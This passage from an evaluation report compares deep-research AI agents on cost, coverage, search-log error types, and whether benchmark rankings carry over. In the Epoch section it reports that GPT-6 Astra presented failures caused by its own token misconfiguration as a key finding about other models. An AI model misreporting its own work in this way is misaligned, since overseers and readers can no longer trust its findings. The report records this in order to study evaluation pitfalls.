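The TREC 2026 runs from Zendel and colleagues allow a direct comparison of cost and quality. The coverage columns give strict vital recall.

| Agent | Main model | Cost per narrative | Human rubrics (17 narratives) | Human nuggets (25) |
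|---|---|---|---|---|
| facets | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.04 | 0.831 | 0.627 |
| facetrag | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.11 | 0.600 | 0.460 |
| owa-glm5 | GLM-5 | $0.52 | 0.853 | 0.550 |
| sol-default | GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.57 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| brief-hybrid | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.16 | 0.892 | 0.691 |
| brief-base | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.36 | 0.824 | 0.691 |
| sol-research-first | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.82 | 0.892 | 0.684 |

The open-weight agent, owa-glm5, cost less than a fifth as much as sol-research-first. Its coverage was 4 points lower on the first batch of narratives and 13 points lower on the second. Assessors clearly preferred its answers in the first batch but had no clear preference in the second. Sol-research-first may be worth the higher price to a buyer who needs every important fact, but a buyer who wants readable answers has little reason to pay it based on these results.

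Some agents are poor value on both measures. The facets agent cost less than facetrag and covered more, so there is no reason to choose facetrag if only coverage matters. Brief-hybrid matched sol-research-first and cost 24% less.

On the human rubrics, the cheapest agent, facets, had slightly higher coverage than sol-default, which cost 39 times as much. But it had much lower coverage than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the automatic nuggets, and an automated judge rarely preferred it to the organisers' baseline. NIST's assessors did not compare its answers side by side with others, so it's unclear whether readers would like them.

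The difference between $0.52 and $2.82 is small compared with the cost of a reader's time, since it equals about 80 seconds of work for someone paid $100 an hour. The players' union should therefore choose the agent whose briefings its lawyers can check and use fastest, unless it plans to produce many thousands of them.

The costs also exclude development, grading and failed attempts to write the answers. A more realistic figure is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If a fifth of owa-glm5's attempts failed and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, its cost would rise from $0.52 to $0.65 per usable answer.

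### Errors in short answers and in reports

Yu and colleagues studied complete logs of agents' searches to find out why agents fail. They read a sample of the logs to decide which kinds of poor decision to look for. A program picked out each tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, and GPT-5 then looked for those poor decisions and for technical faults, such as malformed calls and blocked pages.

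The table shows the decisions of two agents on 100 BrowseComp questions. Some attempts had more than one error.

| Error | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or poorly aimed queries | 47 | 41 |
| Relying on snippets without opening pages | 17 | 20 |
| Overlooking evidence already found | 12 | 2 |
| Following irrelevant leads | 9 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 4 | 20 |
| No error | 17 | 14 |

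The agents had similar accuracy, 17% and 15%, but different weaknesses. GPT-5 mini might improve with a rule that made it check every clue before stopping. The same rule would probably do little for MiroThinker-30B, which rarely stopped early and mainly needed better queries.

For reports, the researchers ran two other agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench.

| Error | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step-DeepResearch (Step-3.5-Flash) |
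|---|---|---|
| Drifting away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Adding claims that the evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignoring contradictions or relying too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

The two agents' error-free shares differ by 31 points, but their overall scores for report quality differ by only 5.6 points (53.6 and 48.0), partly because DeepResearch Bench's formula compresses differences. Using GPT-5 to judge the logs may have favoured Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5.

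In these results, short answers seem to fail during the search and reports during the writing, partly because the judge had a different list of errors for each format. The list for reports had no entry for a poor query or for stopping too early, so the judge could not record such errors even if they were common. The study also can't show whether a good BrowseComp agent writes good reports, because no agent attempted both.

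Technical faults need to be considered separately. On BrowseComp, MiroThinker-30B had a fault in a quarter of its steps, and websites blocked it in 392 of 4,666 steps. A blocked page reflects the test conditions more than the agent's skill. Agents can also recover from faults. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions for AI assistants, the same agent had a fault in 72% of its steps but still answered 63% of the questions correctly.

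Correct answers are worth inspecting too. On XBench-DS, another test of multi-step searching, GPT-5 mini answered 41% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of its attempts were free of poor decisions. At least 22% of the questions therefore had a correct answer despite a flawed search. A tester who reads only the failures would miss these flaws, which may lead to wrong answers on other questions.

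### Whether rankings carry over to reports

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* gives results for the same three agents on short answers, lists and reports. The report score is the average of a quality score and a factual accuracy score over 50 requests.

| Agent | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 67.9 | 67.9 | 76.9 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0 | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 | 80.6 | 78.0 |

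The systems rank in the same order on all three tests, but a 20-point gap on BrowseComp is just 1 point on reports. With 50 requests, a gap that small could easily be chance.

H1 adds two kinds of checking to MiroThinker-1.7: one checks individual steps, and the other reviews the collected evidence and requests more if it is insufficient. This suits BrowseComp, where an agent can test a candidate answer against every clue. On 295 questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed, checking individual steps raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. Selecting questions this way probably exaggerates the gain, because some of MiroThinker-1.7's failures were bad luck. A report has no single answer to check against clues, which may explain why H1's advantage is smaller on reports.

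The paper also lists scores for other companies' systems. The table shows how closely the rankings of these systems and the MiroThinker agents match the BrowseComp ranking. Each row includes every system with both scores, so the set of systems differs from row to row.

| Test compared with BrowseComp | Systems | Pairs in opposite order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 11 | 9 of 55 | 0.66 |
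| DeepSearchQA | 10 | 15 of 45 | 0.33 |
| Reports | 9 | 17 of 36 | 0.06 |

Model rankings agree less with the BrowseComp ranking as the tasks become less like BrowseComp, and the ranking by report score is almost unrelated to it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest BrowseComp score of the nine models, 84.0%, but the lowest report score, 68.0. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on BrowseComp, 82.7%, but had the highest report score, 81.0.

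These figures are weaker evidence than the results for the three MiroThinker agents. The other companies' BrowseComp scores are published figures for models, while their report scores are for deep-research products that may use different settings. The MiroThinker team also ran the report test itself, and two of its agents scored low on BrowseComp but high on reports. Without its three agents, tau for reports rises to 0.20.

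MiroMind's *MiroEval* (2026) provides a second set of report scores, from 13 systems and 100 tasks, 30 of which include files such as images or spreadsheets. On the 70 text-only tasks, the overall scores of the same six outside systems have a tau of 0.60 with their BrowseComp scores, assuming that the OpenAI and ChatGLM products in *MiroEval* ran on the models in the BrowseComp comparison. So the two sets of report scores correlate quite differently with BrowseComp. Six systems are also too few to establish the correlation, since Zendel and colleagues found that a tau of 0.60 among six systems was not statistically significant.

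A BrowseComp ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent to write reports, though the evidence doesn't show that finding answers and writing reports are unrelated abilities. All the systems here are fairly strong. The rankings would probably agree more if the set included much weaker agents, because an agent that can barely search is likely to do badly at both tasks.

Even when systems are all writing reports, their ranking depends on which quality is measured. *MiroEval* separately scores the writing and analysis, the accuracy of the claims and the research process. On text-only tasks, Kimi-K2.5's product scored 75.7 for writing and analysis, second only to MiroThinker-H1, but its accuracy score of 65.4 was among the lowest. Manus had the lowest score for writing and analysis, 55.4, but scored 72.6 for accuracy, higher than Kimi.

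The process scores also reveal a weakness that readers of the report could not see. Claude Opus 4.6's product scored 81.0 for including its main research findings in the report, but only 47.1 for whether the report's conclusions could be traced to the research. Some conclusions may have come from the model's memory or from unsupported synthesis. Such a report may still be accurate, but its quality is a poor measure of how well the product searched.

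MiroThinker-H1 had the highest overall score in *MiroEval*, but its maker modelled 65 of the 100 tasks on requests from internal tests of its own research system, so the tasks may suit its agents better than other companies' agents. Human judges ranked the systems in close agreement with the automatic ranking (tau 0.91), which supports the grading but not the choice of tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

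Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on work that its staff normally do. The first round used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks include work that a deep-research agent also has to do, such as planning a study and interpreting its results, though most of them don't test search.

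In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing staff, because the remaining criteria may be the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. An average rubric score can therefore look respectable even when no answer is ready to use. A tester can avoid this problem by also reporting the share of answers that need no correction.

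While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked the finished report only for a clearly stated finding with supporting data might have missed the mistake and given GPT-6 Astra credit.

Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps a test difficult, as it did with BrowseComp, but it lowers the average score.

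The second round, in November 2026, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the work tasks.

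On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt resembles stopping a search too early, which BrowseComp can expose because a hasty answer is usually wrong. These benchmarks are less likely to reveal trouble picking out key findings, because a BrowseComp question already specifies what to find and a long TREC answer can include minor facts alongside the vital ones without losing nugget credit. The players' union could test that skill directly by asking each agent for the three findings that matter most to the union's lawyers and having the lawyers compare them with their own choices.
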